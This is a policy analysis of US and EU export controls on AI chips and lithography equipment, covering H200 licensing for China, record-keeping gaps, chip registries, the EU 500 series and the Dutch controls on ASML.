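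The remaining conditions concern the customer. Besides the customer screening and the list of remote users mentioned earlier, Nvidia has to certify that the chips are not for military or weapons use and describe the customer's physical security. If the customer rents the chips out, Nvidia must also verify that no model weights trained on them will go to users not listed in the application, unless BIS approves. Nvidia can collect promises, but it has no obvious way to check what a Chinese data center does with a finished model.

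Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, argued in a BIS press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly warns against jeopardizing American companies' lead in a "misguided effort to keep China in a technological box". The first argument against the sales is that the H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

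Beijing's objections have made it hard to judge either argument by results. Brookings writes that by mid-May 2026 no Chinese company had bought a single H200, although Washington had cleared ten buyers. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies asked to export 3.4 million chips to China and received approval for roughly a quarter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records.

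Inquisitr also reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, twice the limit that Quartz reported. BIS may have applied the limit to each subsidiary separately. If so, the limit would do little to restrain a large corporate group. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list doesn't itself bar them from buying chips, and the Defense Department added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses.

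### The vacant office in Beijing

In November 2026, New York Times reporters visited the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Trump administration had allowed to build H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of their article, describes an empty gray shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company. New Matrix was 17 months old and had little online presence, yet it had passed the Commerce Department's security review.

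彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, adds that Chinese company records connect New Matrix's owner to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but nobody has proved this. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the newspaper found empty offices for two approved companies, whose executives often had links to firms under US sanctions. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the license terms.

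The empty office suggests a weak review, though it doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips. Companies sometimes register at one address and work at another, and New Matrix may never have received an H200. But in the January rule, BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of applicants' certifications, and visiting the registered address is about the simplest check available. Either nobody visited, or officials had an explanation they haven't shared. Any exporter would see a red flag in a young company with no visible business and an empty office, and the government should have too.

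The link to the fund also shows why the suspended extension of the Entity List mattered. A search of the list for "New Matrix" would have found nothing. The extension could have covered the company, but only if listed companies owned at least half of it, and the reports mention only a connection.

### From worldwide quotas to five countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took a very different approach to diversion. It would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for eighteen allies and partners. Most other countries would have had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. Officials would have presumed approval until a country used up its quota, then refused further licenses. Small orders would not have needed a license except in arms-embargoed countries, and trusted data center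 companies could have applied for a general approval, valid either worldwide or in named locations.

The quotas applied worldwide, which was an advantage because it left fewer alternatives for a smuggler who, unable to buy through Malaysia, might try Thailand. A limit on each country's total also restricts the damage from buyers whom nobody suspects. But the rule made many harmless sales depend on US government approval, and it put NATO members such as Poland and Portugal outside the favored group. Morrison Foerster recounts that industry and US partners protested before BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025.

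BIS told exporters to ignore the EAR's worldwide license requirement, except for its older parts, which still applied. This spared companies the paperwork, but BIS had no replacement ready, and the requirement stayed in the EAR for a year and a half. During that time, buyers in Southeast Asia without a Chinese parent company could generally get advanced chips without a license.

The November 2026 rule formally replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The table shows how the changes affect an ordinary H100 sale to a company in Malaysia, depending on where the company's ultimate parent is.

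| Rules | Malaysian parent | Chinese parent | American parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to November 2026, as enforced | no license | license | no license |
| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | license, with approval presumed up to the quota | license | license, unless the company had a general approval |
| Since 19 November 2026 | license | license | no license, but the seller must report the sale |

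The new requirement is much narrower than the worldwide one and does not apply to most countries. It also lets officials review a Malaysian buyer before the chips arrive. The headquarters rule allowed this only if the seller had found that the buyer had a Chinese parent company. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule as a whole in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

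The exemption for American companies lets the large US cloud providers keep expanding in Malaysia while local competitors wait for licenses. BIS presumably trusts American companies more and can punish them more easily. But the exemption depends on where the parent company is based, and an American company's Malaysian data center could still have harmful customers.

Because the rule lists only five countries, smugglers may also reroute chips through others. The rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries, and BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on governments that tolerate evasion. To use these powers in time, officials would have to notice the new route, but ordinary buyers in most other countries still don't need a license. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

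## What licensing records, and what goes unseen without it

To add a sixth country to the list in time, officials would have to spot unusual sales in a place where hardly anyone applies for a license, so they would have to rely on other records of the trade. An export produces a lot of ordinary paperwork, most of which would exist without any export control.

### The paperwork behind one sale

Suppose a server builder in California sells 125 servers, containing a thousand H100s, to a data center in Saudi Arabia through a reseller. The exporter must apply to BIS for a license, naming the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user, and stating the quantity, value, total TPP and intended use. These details describe a planned sale, and the exporter may ship all, some or none of the order during the license's term, usually four years. This is how 879,000 chips for China could appear in US records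 as "Approved, not shipped".

Before the chips arrive, the buyer also signs an end-use statement promising to use them for a stated purpose.

Before the cargo leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight company files Electronic Export Information through a government computer system. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can see these filings, but the public can't. A filing includes the parties, destination, ECCN, quantity and value, but has no field for chips' serial numbers.

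A bigger gap is that the filing covers only goods leaving the United States. If the builder assembles the servers in Taiwan and ships them straight to Saudi Arabia, it still needs a license, but it doesn't file anything in the American system. (The H200s that BIS now considers for China have to pass through the United States, so each of those shipments would produce a filing.)

The remaining documents are commercial. The invoice names whoever pays. The bill of lading, or the air waybill for air freight, describes the cargo and the parties to the shipment. The receiving log at the destination is the first evidence that anything arrived, and it may list serial numbers.

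| Record | Who has it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| License application | exporter, BIS and the other reviewing departments | whether the sale went ahead |
| End-use statement | buyer and exporter; BIS can ask for it | what the buyer really does with the chips |
| Electronic export filing | exporter, BIS, Census Bureau, customs | serial numbers, and shipments that start abroad |
| Invoice | seller and buyer | the user, if the buyer resells |
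| Bill of lading or air waybill | shipper, carrier and recipient | the user, if the cargo goes to a freight company |
| Receiving log | warehouse or data center | chips that leave again later |

The EAR require companies to keep their records for five years after the export, or after the latest reexport or diversion they know about. A diversion that the exporter never hears of doesn't restart the five-year period. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so an exporter can discard its records while the chips are still running.

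None of these documents shows how many chips are in a building today. If a data center received 2,000 chips in 2024 and 3,000 in 2025, then sold 1,500, the license and export files would still add up to 5,000. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show cumulative shipments, and that the general recordkeeping rule did not require inventory logs. The November 2026 rule amends that part of the EAR too, so the gap may now be narrower.

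Resale is the other weak spot. Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro. The distributors mostly sell to smaller resellers, and BIS can't easily read a foreign reseller's files without help from the local government. Companies further up the supply chain aren't liable for a reseller's diversion unless they had "knowledge" of it, in the broad sense described earlier.

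Avellar and Grunewald therefore consider it infeasible to trace every chip. They suggest tracing a random sample through the documents, mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. Even for that purpose, they rate the method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated corporate structures. BIS already has the legal power to carry out such reviews, but it is unclear how systematically it does so. The agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and it would have to request many of the records from whoever holds them.

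### Data centers that report what they hold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets better information from data center operators in its "validated end user" program, which it opened to data centers in October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that BIS vets an operator once, and exporters can then supply it under a general authorization. BIS designed the authorization to cover almost every controlled item a data center needs, not only chips, but excluded a category of military items.

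In return, the operators must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year. BIS no longer reviews every shipment in advance, but it learns how many chips each operator has on hand, which it can't learn from ordinary licensing.

Chips that disappear just after an operator files a report may go unnoticed for six months, and an operator who sold them could keep listing them. But the operator would then be claiming that particular chips were in a particular building, and an inspector could expose the lie by asking to see them. A more basic problem is that BIS has its best records on the operators that passed its strictest vetting, which are presumably among the least likely to divert anything.

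### Taking the license away

Suppose the thousand H100s went to a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor in 2025, when the sale needed no license. The commercial documents would still exist, and the American seller would have to keep its records for five years, since that duty doesn't depend on a license. If the servers left from an American port, there would also be an export filing with the right ECCN. But BIS would not receive an application or the buyer's declaration to the government. For a shipment straight from Taiwan, it might have no record at all unless it asked the seller.

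Anyone without access to the seller's files would have to rely on indirect evidence, starting with customs statistics. Governments publish monthly trade figures by product and country, but the international product codes group AI servers with ordinary ones. Analysts can compare Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia with Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan. A gap may mean that goods only passed through Malaysia, but it can also come from differences in timing and valuation.

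Company accounts can also mislead about where chips go. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore because it sorted sales by the customer's billing address. Less than 2 percent of its revenue came from products shipped there. A reader who saw only the 18 percent figure could have suspected large-scale diversion through Singapore, when many customers were just having their invoices sent there. The figures couldn't rule out diversion either, because Nvidia did not publish where each customer's chips ended up.

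Electricity use is harder to disguise, but it is not a very specific sign of AI training. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, little more than a hundred American homes use. Modern training runs need far more. But the November 2026 rule sets its licensing threshold for data centers serving Chinese companies at 12 million TPP, which is only about 760 H100s. With their servers and cooling, those would draw roughly a megawatt, which would not stand out in a region full of data centers. Climate simulations and financial modeling also use a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes such work for AI training.

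Satellite images can help find unreported data centers by showing large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images can reveal them by their heat. But the images don't show who supplied the chips inside, or whether there are 3,000 or 5,000 of them.

Cloud companies' billing records are much more detailed. According to Ansari, providers already record which types of chips each customer uses, for how many hours and in what network arrangement. Providers create these records for commercial reasons, with or without a license requirement. But each provider sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover companies that run their own chips. A foreign government would also need a legal basis to demand the records.

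Journalists have found things that officials missed, such as New Matrix's empty office. But in that case, the reporters had the name of a company that the US government had approved. Without licensing, they would have had to pick it out from all the businesses in China that might want AI chips.

### Why the missing license matters

Suppose an inspector visits the data center in Johor and finds 700 of the thousand chips. If the sale had needed a license, the license would have named the end user, and the owner would have to explain where the other 300 went. Without a license, the owner can say it sold them to a company in Penang. Before November 2026, it could generally do so legally without anyone's permission, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent company. The inspector would have learned that the chips had moved, but not that anything was wrong. Avellar and Grunewald make the more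 general point that inspectors can check whether chips are in the right place only if they have a record of where the chips should be.

There may also be no offense by the seller to investigate, since an American company that supplied the Malaysian buyer in good faith broke no US rule, even if the chips later went to China. Whoever sent them to China did break one, but investigators would need evidence of that second shipment, and the people who have it are the least likely to hand it over. With a license, a violation can occur earlier, because a false statement in the application or a transfer to an unapproved user is already illegal.

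Some transactions never appear in licensing records because the law does not define them as exports. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center that rented chips to a Chinese company therefore had no reason to ask BIS for permission, and BIS had no regular way to learn about the customer. Most dual-use goods can likewise move between European Union member states without a license.

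Confusion about a rule can also keep sales out of licensing records. For about a year, sellers were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied, so they may have made some sales without applying for a license that was formally required.

Malaysia has filled part of this gap itself. Since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). In November 2026 its trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left lawfully. The ministry can compare any evidence of a departure with its permit files, but only for chips that left after the requirement began, because no such permit existed before then.

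The case of Megaspeed, a big buyer of Nvidia chips, shows that whether a sale needs a license can depend on who owns the buyer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, but it is registered in Singapore. If its ultimate parent is in China, sales of advanced chips to it have needed a license since November 2023. If not, sales to its Southeast Asian data centers generally needed none until November 2026. So it isn't clear whether the lack of a license for a given sale would be evidence of a crime or simply normal. Requiring a license for sales to every buyer in the country avoids this problem, because the seller has to apply no matter who owns the buyer.

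Comparing countries or years by the number of recorded violations is risky. A country where no license was needed will have few recorded violations, however many chips pass through it. If BIS finds more violations in Malaysia in 2027, the new license requirement could explain the increase even if smuggling has fallen.

### Does restriction make the data worse?

There is a good argument that banning chip exports can increase the number of chips that go untracked, even if it reduces total trade. When the trade is legal, buyers pay by ordinary bank transfer, sellers publish their revenue, and engineers publicly discuss their new computers. Under a ban, the remaining buyers have a reason to use front companies and false labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China openly imports 100,000 chips and outsiders can account for 90,000 of them. A ban then cuts imports to 20,000, all smuggled and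 none accounted for. Total imports have fallen by 80%, but the number of untracked chips has doubled from 10,000 to 20,000.

The H200 case lends this some support. Once the US government was willing to approve sales, companies applied to export 3.4 million chips to China, and officials learned which Chinese companies wanted them and how many. Applicants must also supply the lists of remote users mentioned earlier, which BIS would have had little chance of getting while it was turning everyone down.

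But open trade was never as transparent as in the invented example. Nvidia reported sales of $7.1 billion to China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2022, before the controls. That figure included gaming hardware and chips that manufacturers in China built into products for export. It did not identify buyers, so an official could not have used it to work out whether a particular laboratory had a hundred AI chips or ten thousand. Military buyers also had reasons to hide their purchases before AI chips were controlled.

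A ban also lets investigators collect evidence. Prosecutors can demand bank records and private messages when they suspect a crime, and an employee who sees someone relabeling servers can report it. This evidence can be very detailed, but it covers only the cases that came to light, so it is a poor basis for estimating the total.

The argument about hidden trade is therefore strong against a ban but much weaker against a license requirement when honest buyers expect approval. Those buyers have a reason to apply, and a buyer who avoids applying attracts suspicion. But approval has to come quickly enough to be worth waiting for, and the 2025 backlog at BIS gave even legitimate customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

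### Recording without restricting

A government that wants information can require reports without making anyone wait for permission. The exclusion for American-owned buyers in the November 2026 rule works this way, and Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must do the reporting. Similarly, EconoTimes reports that data centers serving Chinese companies can avoid the new license requirement if they meet reporting requirements and the computing is only for commercial recommender systems.

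When an American-owned data center in Malaysia buys chips, a report gives BIS a record of the sale that it would not have had a month earlier. A report is weaker than a license because BIS can't stop the shipment while it looks into the buyer, and because no official has approved a particular end user or use to compare with later events. The seller also knows little about what happens after delivery. If the data center moves the chips to a sister company in Indonesia, it would have to report the transfer, and BIS would have to notice if it didn't. The records will stay accurate only if the reporting duty applies to every later transfer.

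In November 2023, BIS also began requiring advance notice for exports of certain chips just below its main threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. Exporters had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS could respond by requiring a license. This gives officials a chance to intervene in suspicious cases and let the rest go ahead, but 25 days is not long to investigate a company in another country.

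Reporting duties can also cover chips that never cross a border. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for reports on computing clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s counting 8-bit operations. Ansari considers the order proof that such reporting is administratively workable. That may overstate the case, because BIS had proposed but not finished a detailed reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had reason to lie.

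A chip registry would go further, by keeping one entry for each chip throughout its life. Ansari mentions registries as one part of a proposed "Global Compute Pause Button". A basic version might work like this:

1. The chip designer enters an identifier for every chip it has made, and the packaging company confirms the total.
2. Each seller records the new owner and the delivery address.
3. The owner updates the entry when it moves, sells or scraps the chip, and confirms its holdings once or twice a year.
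4. Auditors pick chips at random from the registry and ask to see them.

Anyone could buy a chip without permission, but the law would require owners to be identified. Nvidia sells a few million AI chips a year, so the database would be small compared with a national car register.

Because the registry lists individual chips, an auditor can check a data center by inspecting a small sample. Suppose the registry places 10,000 chips there and 500 of them are gone. An auditor who asks to see 60 chips picked at random from the list has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is gone, since the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or less than 5 percent. If only 100 were gone, the auditor would need to ask for about 300. This wouldn't work if the registry recorded only the total, because the owner could show the auditor any 60 chips in the building.

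The identifier has to be hard to fake. In a case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to pass them off as real servers that had gone to China. Some recent chips can identify themselves electronically, so a sticker alone would not be enough to fake one.

It would also be hard to make foreign owners keep their entries current. A smuggler could leave a chip registered in Johor after shipping it to Shenzhen, and the false entry would stand until an audit. The United States could refuse to sell more chips to owners who fail audits, but that wouldn't deter a shell company set up for one purchase. Honest companies would also have reason to object, since the registry would show exactly how much computing power each of them had. And the registry would start with a gap of several million chips, because many of those sold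 since 2022 have changed hands without anyone reporting the new owner.

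## European controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

A European seller has to obey European law as well as the American rules. Suppose a distributor in Munich sells a server with eight H100s to a university in Johannesburg. BIS generally requires no license for this sale, because South Africa is in none of the country groups that matter for AI chips, but the European Union has required a license since 15 November 2025.

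### A common list and 27 licensing authorities

The basic law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. It applies in all 27 member states and covers exports, brokering, technical assistance, transit and transfer. Annex I is a common list of controlled items. Anyone exporting a listed item from the Union needs an authorisation, or license, whatever the destination.

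The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the list but doesn't decide export licence applications. Exporters apply to the authority of the member state where they are established. Before approving a sale, that authority has to check whether another member state has refused essentially the same sale and, if so, consult that government. It can still approve the sale if it explains why, so the other government has no veto of the kind CoCom gave its members.

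The Union lets exporters send most listed items to close partners without applying for an individual licence. A general authorisation called EU001 allows this for the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Iceland. Exporters must tell their national authority that they are using EU001, but nobody reviews the customer in advance. Other general authorisations cover narrower cases, such as goods going back to their owner after repair, and member states can issue their own.

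Most listed items can move between member states without a license. The exceptions are in a short separate annex, which includes stealth technology and some nuclear goods but not AI chips. If the Munich distributor sells its server to a reseller in Cyprus, it needs no license, but the sales documents must state that the server is subject to control if it leaves the Union. If the reseller then exports the server from the Union, it applies for a license in Cyprus, where officials may not know of the Munich distributor. In the United States, chips also move freely between states, but one agency handles exports from all of them.

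### Unlisted items

Article 4 of the Regulation is a catch-all control. It applies to unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported weapons. An exporter needs an authorisation if its national authority has told it that its items may be intended for one of these uses. If the exporter learns of such a use itself, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation.

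Suspicion alone triggers this duty only where a member state has extended Article 4 in its own law. According to the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), fifteen member states and the Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium have done so, while eleven member states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, have not. BIS's broad definition of knowledge probably requires more of an exporter than Article 4 does in those eleven countries.

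It is also doubtful whether the military part of the catch-all applies to China. The EU's arms embargo on China is a 1989 declaration by heads of government, made after the Tiananmen Square massacre. Under the Regulation, an arms embargo must rest on a formal decision by the Council (the ministers of the member states), the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. If the 1989 declaration doesn't qualify, a European company could knowingly sell an unlisted chip to a Chinese army laboratory without triggering that part of Article 4.

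Member states can also keep national lists under Article 9, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes a compilation of these lists, most recently in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Article 10 lets one member state require a license for an item that only another member state lists. Without Article 10, a company with factories in two countries could ship from the one with the shorter list. But the exporter needs the license only if its own authority has informed it of a worrying use, so officials have to hear about the sale beforehand.

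### The 500 series

National lists became more important after 2022, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could no longer agree on many additions. As a result, an item might need a license in Spain but not in Portugal. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* describes a solution the Commission suggested in a January 2024 white paper. Article 17 lets the Commission amend Annex I to match international commitments that the member states have accepted. The Commission proposed using this power for items that a few countries had blocked in the international arrangements but the others supported.

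The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that on 23 May 2025 all the member states told the Commission they had accepted "further commitments in order to control additional items". The procedure still needs unanimity, but among 27 EU governments rather than a group that includes Russia. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, and the new list took effect on 15 November 2025.

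The additions have codes with a 5 in the middle, so exporters call them the 500 series. In 3A501, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Wassenaar items have a 0 in place of the 5. The series includes AI chips, many machines for making them, quantum computers, cooling systems that work close to absolute zero, and electron microscopes suitable for copying chip designs.

The Commission used the same route again a year later. According to *Check your material master* by AEB, a company that sells export control software, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 took effect on 20 November 2026, one day after the new American rule. The Commission's summary, as relayed by AEB, says the additions to the 500 series include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for cleaning single wafers and for extreme ultraviolet lithography. The update also expanded the list of chips in 3A501.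 The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies among the new items.

### Does the list cover an H100?

Under the November 2025 text, entry 3A501.a.16 covers any integrated circuit with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The formula for TPP is almost word for word the American one, and the H100, at about 15,800, is far above the limit. Entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one such chip, so a server with eight H100s bound for Johannesburg needs a license, as does a workstation with only one.

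However, the European threshold is higher than the American one, and the 2025 entry has no performance-density test. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical chip equivalent to a quarter of an H100.

| Chip | TPP (approx.) | US entry 3A090 | EU entry 3A501, November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | no | no |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,990 | yes | no |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5,300 | yes | no |
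| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | yes | yes |
| Quarter of an H100 | 3,960 | yes | no |

The American density test would still cover an H100 split into four chips. The new entries in the 2025 European text would not have covered those chips or a server full of them. The November 2026 update expanded 3A501, so it may have changed some answers in the last column.

An error in the official text matters for the A100, which is close to the threshold. A technical note in Annex I gives two examples of speeds that reach a TPP of 6,000. The first, 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, is correct. The second, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, gives a TPP of only 4,800 and should be 375 trillion. The drafters probably adapted the American example, where the threshold is 4,800, and changed only one of the two speeds. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so an exporter relying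 on the example would apply for a license that the formula does not require.

The rules allow some flexibility for other products. A chip specially designed for other equipment takes the status of that equipment, so a processor made for driverless cars might not need a license even with a TPP above 6,000. For products other than computers, officials consider whether the chip is the main element and whether someone could feasibly remove it. This should stop an exporter from evading the controls by putting H100s in a cheap machine and declaring it as a printer.

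Before 2025, the Union already controlled some AI servers, more or less by accident, under an older entry, 4A003. This entry covers computers whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops, a measure that counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Such calculations matter for simulating weather or nuclear explosions, but AI developers mostly use much shorter numbers. By Nvidia's published speeds, one H100 falls below the limit and eight exceed it, if they count as sharing memory. Nvidia has removed nearly all the 64-bit speed from a later chip, the B300, so eight B300s would be far below the limit, although they are much better than eight H100s at training AI models.

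### How the European system differs from the American one

European law has no foreign direct product rule and generally doesn't control what happens to an item after it has left the Union. If the university in Johannesburg sells its server to a company in Shenzhen, it needs no European license for the resale, although the US rules cover the resale directly. The German authorities could have made the university promise not to resell, but they would have little power to enforce that promise in South Africa.

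For AI chips, the European list adds a second license requirement to a trade that the United States already controls, and it usually affects only the few chips that pass through Europe on their way elsewhere. But it covers more destinations than the US controls do. European exporters have needed a license to send H100s to Malaysia since November 2025, a year before BIS required one for every Malaysian buyer without an American parent company. European officials may therefore have a year of records on a route about which BIS had limited information, though probably for a small number of chips.

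The EU also has no general counterpart to the US Entity List. Its Russia sanctions name companies, including some in China, that have supplied the Russian military. But when a member state refuses a dual-use license because it distrusts the buyer, it shares the refusal with other authorities through a confidential database. A company in Spain can't look up whether Germany has refused a license to export to the same customer, and has to apply for its own license to find out.

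The Regulation requires more published data than American law does. The Commission must report every year on the number and value of licenses by type of item and destination, and on refusals. BIS treats individual applications as confidential, and the figure of 879,000 chips approved for China became public through a congressional committee. But the European figures arrive late. The Commission's January 2025 report covered licenses from 2022. With the same delay, figures for 2026, the first full year of licensing under 3A501, would appear in early 2029. It would also be hard to work out the number of chips from values in euros.

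Better reporting is one of the Regulation's stated aims, so the Commission's current review, which the Regulation requires, should examine it. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026 as part of that review. The United Kingdom keeps a parallel list, and Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) gives 1 December 2026 as the planned start of the list's latest update.

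### Why lithography is Europe's main lever

No European company makes leading AI chips, but nobody can make them at scale without lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. These machines shine light through a patterned mask, or reflect it off one, to print the pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Its older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometers and have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

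Lithography machines are much easier to track than chips. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, 44 of them EUV, while Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. A single EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML's engineers install and maintain it.

Annex I estimates the smallest feature that a machine can print with a simple formula:

smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

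The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and K reflects how much detail the chipmaker can get out of the optics. The older Wassenaar entry, 3B001, covers any machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometers, which includes EUV. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometers or less, calculated with K set at 0.35. The best immersion machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometers, which is 5 nanometers too large for the control to apply.

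The 500 series sets K at 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure. The same machine then comes out at about 36 nanometers, which meets the test. That test alone would have covered every modern immersion machine, so entry 3B501 also requires an overlay error of 1.5 nanometers or less. This means that the machine can line up a new pattern with an existing one on the wafer to within that distance.

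A chipmaker can print finer details than a machine's resolution allows by splitting a pattern across several exposures. Overlay matters because these exposures have to line up almost perfectly. Each one also adds time, cost and defects. The Chinese foundry SMIC is thought to have used this method for the 7-nanometer processor that the analysis company TechInsights found in a Huawei phone in 2023. Banning only EUV machines had therefore not kept China from making fairly advanced chips.

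### How the Netherlands licenses ASML

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. It allowed ASML's license for one to expire in 2019, after pressure from the United States. In March 2023, the Dutch trade minister announced a national control on advanced immersion machines, and since 1 September of that year ASML has needed a license for the NXT:2000i and newer models. The Netherlands thus controlled these machines for more than two years before the EU did so through the 500 series.

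The Dutch export control names no target country. ASML applies to a customs office for import and export licenses, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs decides each case based on the customer and the intended use. The government can also revoke a license after granting it. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a license for two of its immersion lithography models, which affected a small number of customers in China.

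The Dutch and American governments have both claimed authority over exports of two slightly older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Dutch control did not originally cover them because their overlay is too imprecise to meet its 1.5-nanometer limit. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over such machines if they contained any American parts and were going to certain advanced factories in China. The Netherlands adopted much the same restriction in September 2024 by extending its own control to both models. This returned authority to the Dutch government, and ASML then applied there for licenses instead of to BIS.

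The Netherlands can restrict maintenance too. Annex I lists the machines, their specially designed components, and software specially designed for using the machines. ASML may therefore need a license to send a spare part or software update to a Chinese factory that bought its machine legally.

Outsiders learn little about these decisions. In January 2025, Reuters reported that the Dutch government had left most of ASML's sales out of its published figures on dual-use exports. With so few buyers and such expensive machines, totals could reveal individual deals. ASML's annual accounts show that 36 percent of its 2024 revenue came from China, but not which models went to which factories.

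### The dispute over the MATCH Act

Since October 2022, BIS has restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to advanced chip factories in China, as well as the support that Americans may give them. In December 2024, it extended the foreign direct product rule to much foreign-made equipment, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, among other countries. The exemption left control of ASML's exports mostly to the Dutch government.

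Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, writes that a bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would force ASML to follow the same restrictions as its American competitors, under threat of US sanctions. This would in effect bar ASML from selling new machines to China, which now provides about a fifth of its revenue, or servicing those already there. Reiners thinks the bill looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal, but that Congress may now add it to the annual defense bill. Even if it passed, the White House could decide how strictly to apply it.

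IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, citing sovereignty and economic risks. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own stake because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML.

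Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that Europe's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe*, 2026).

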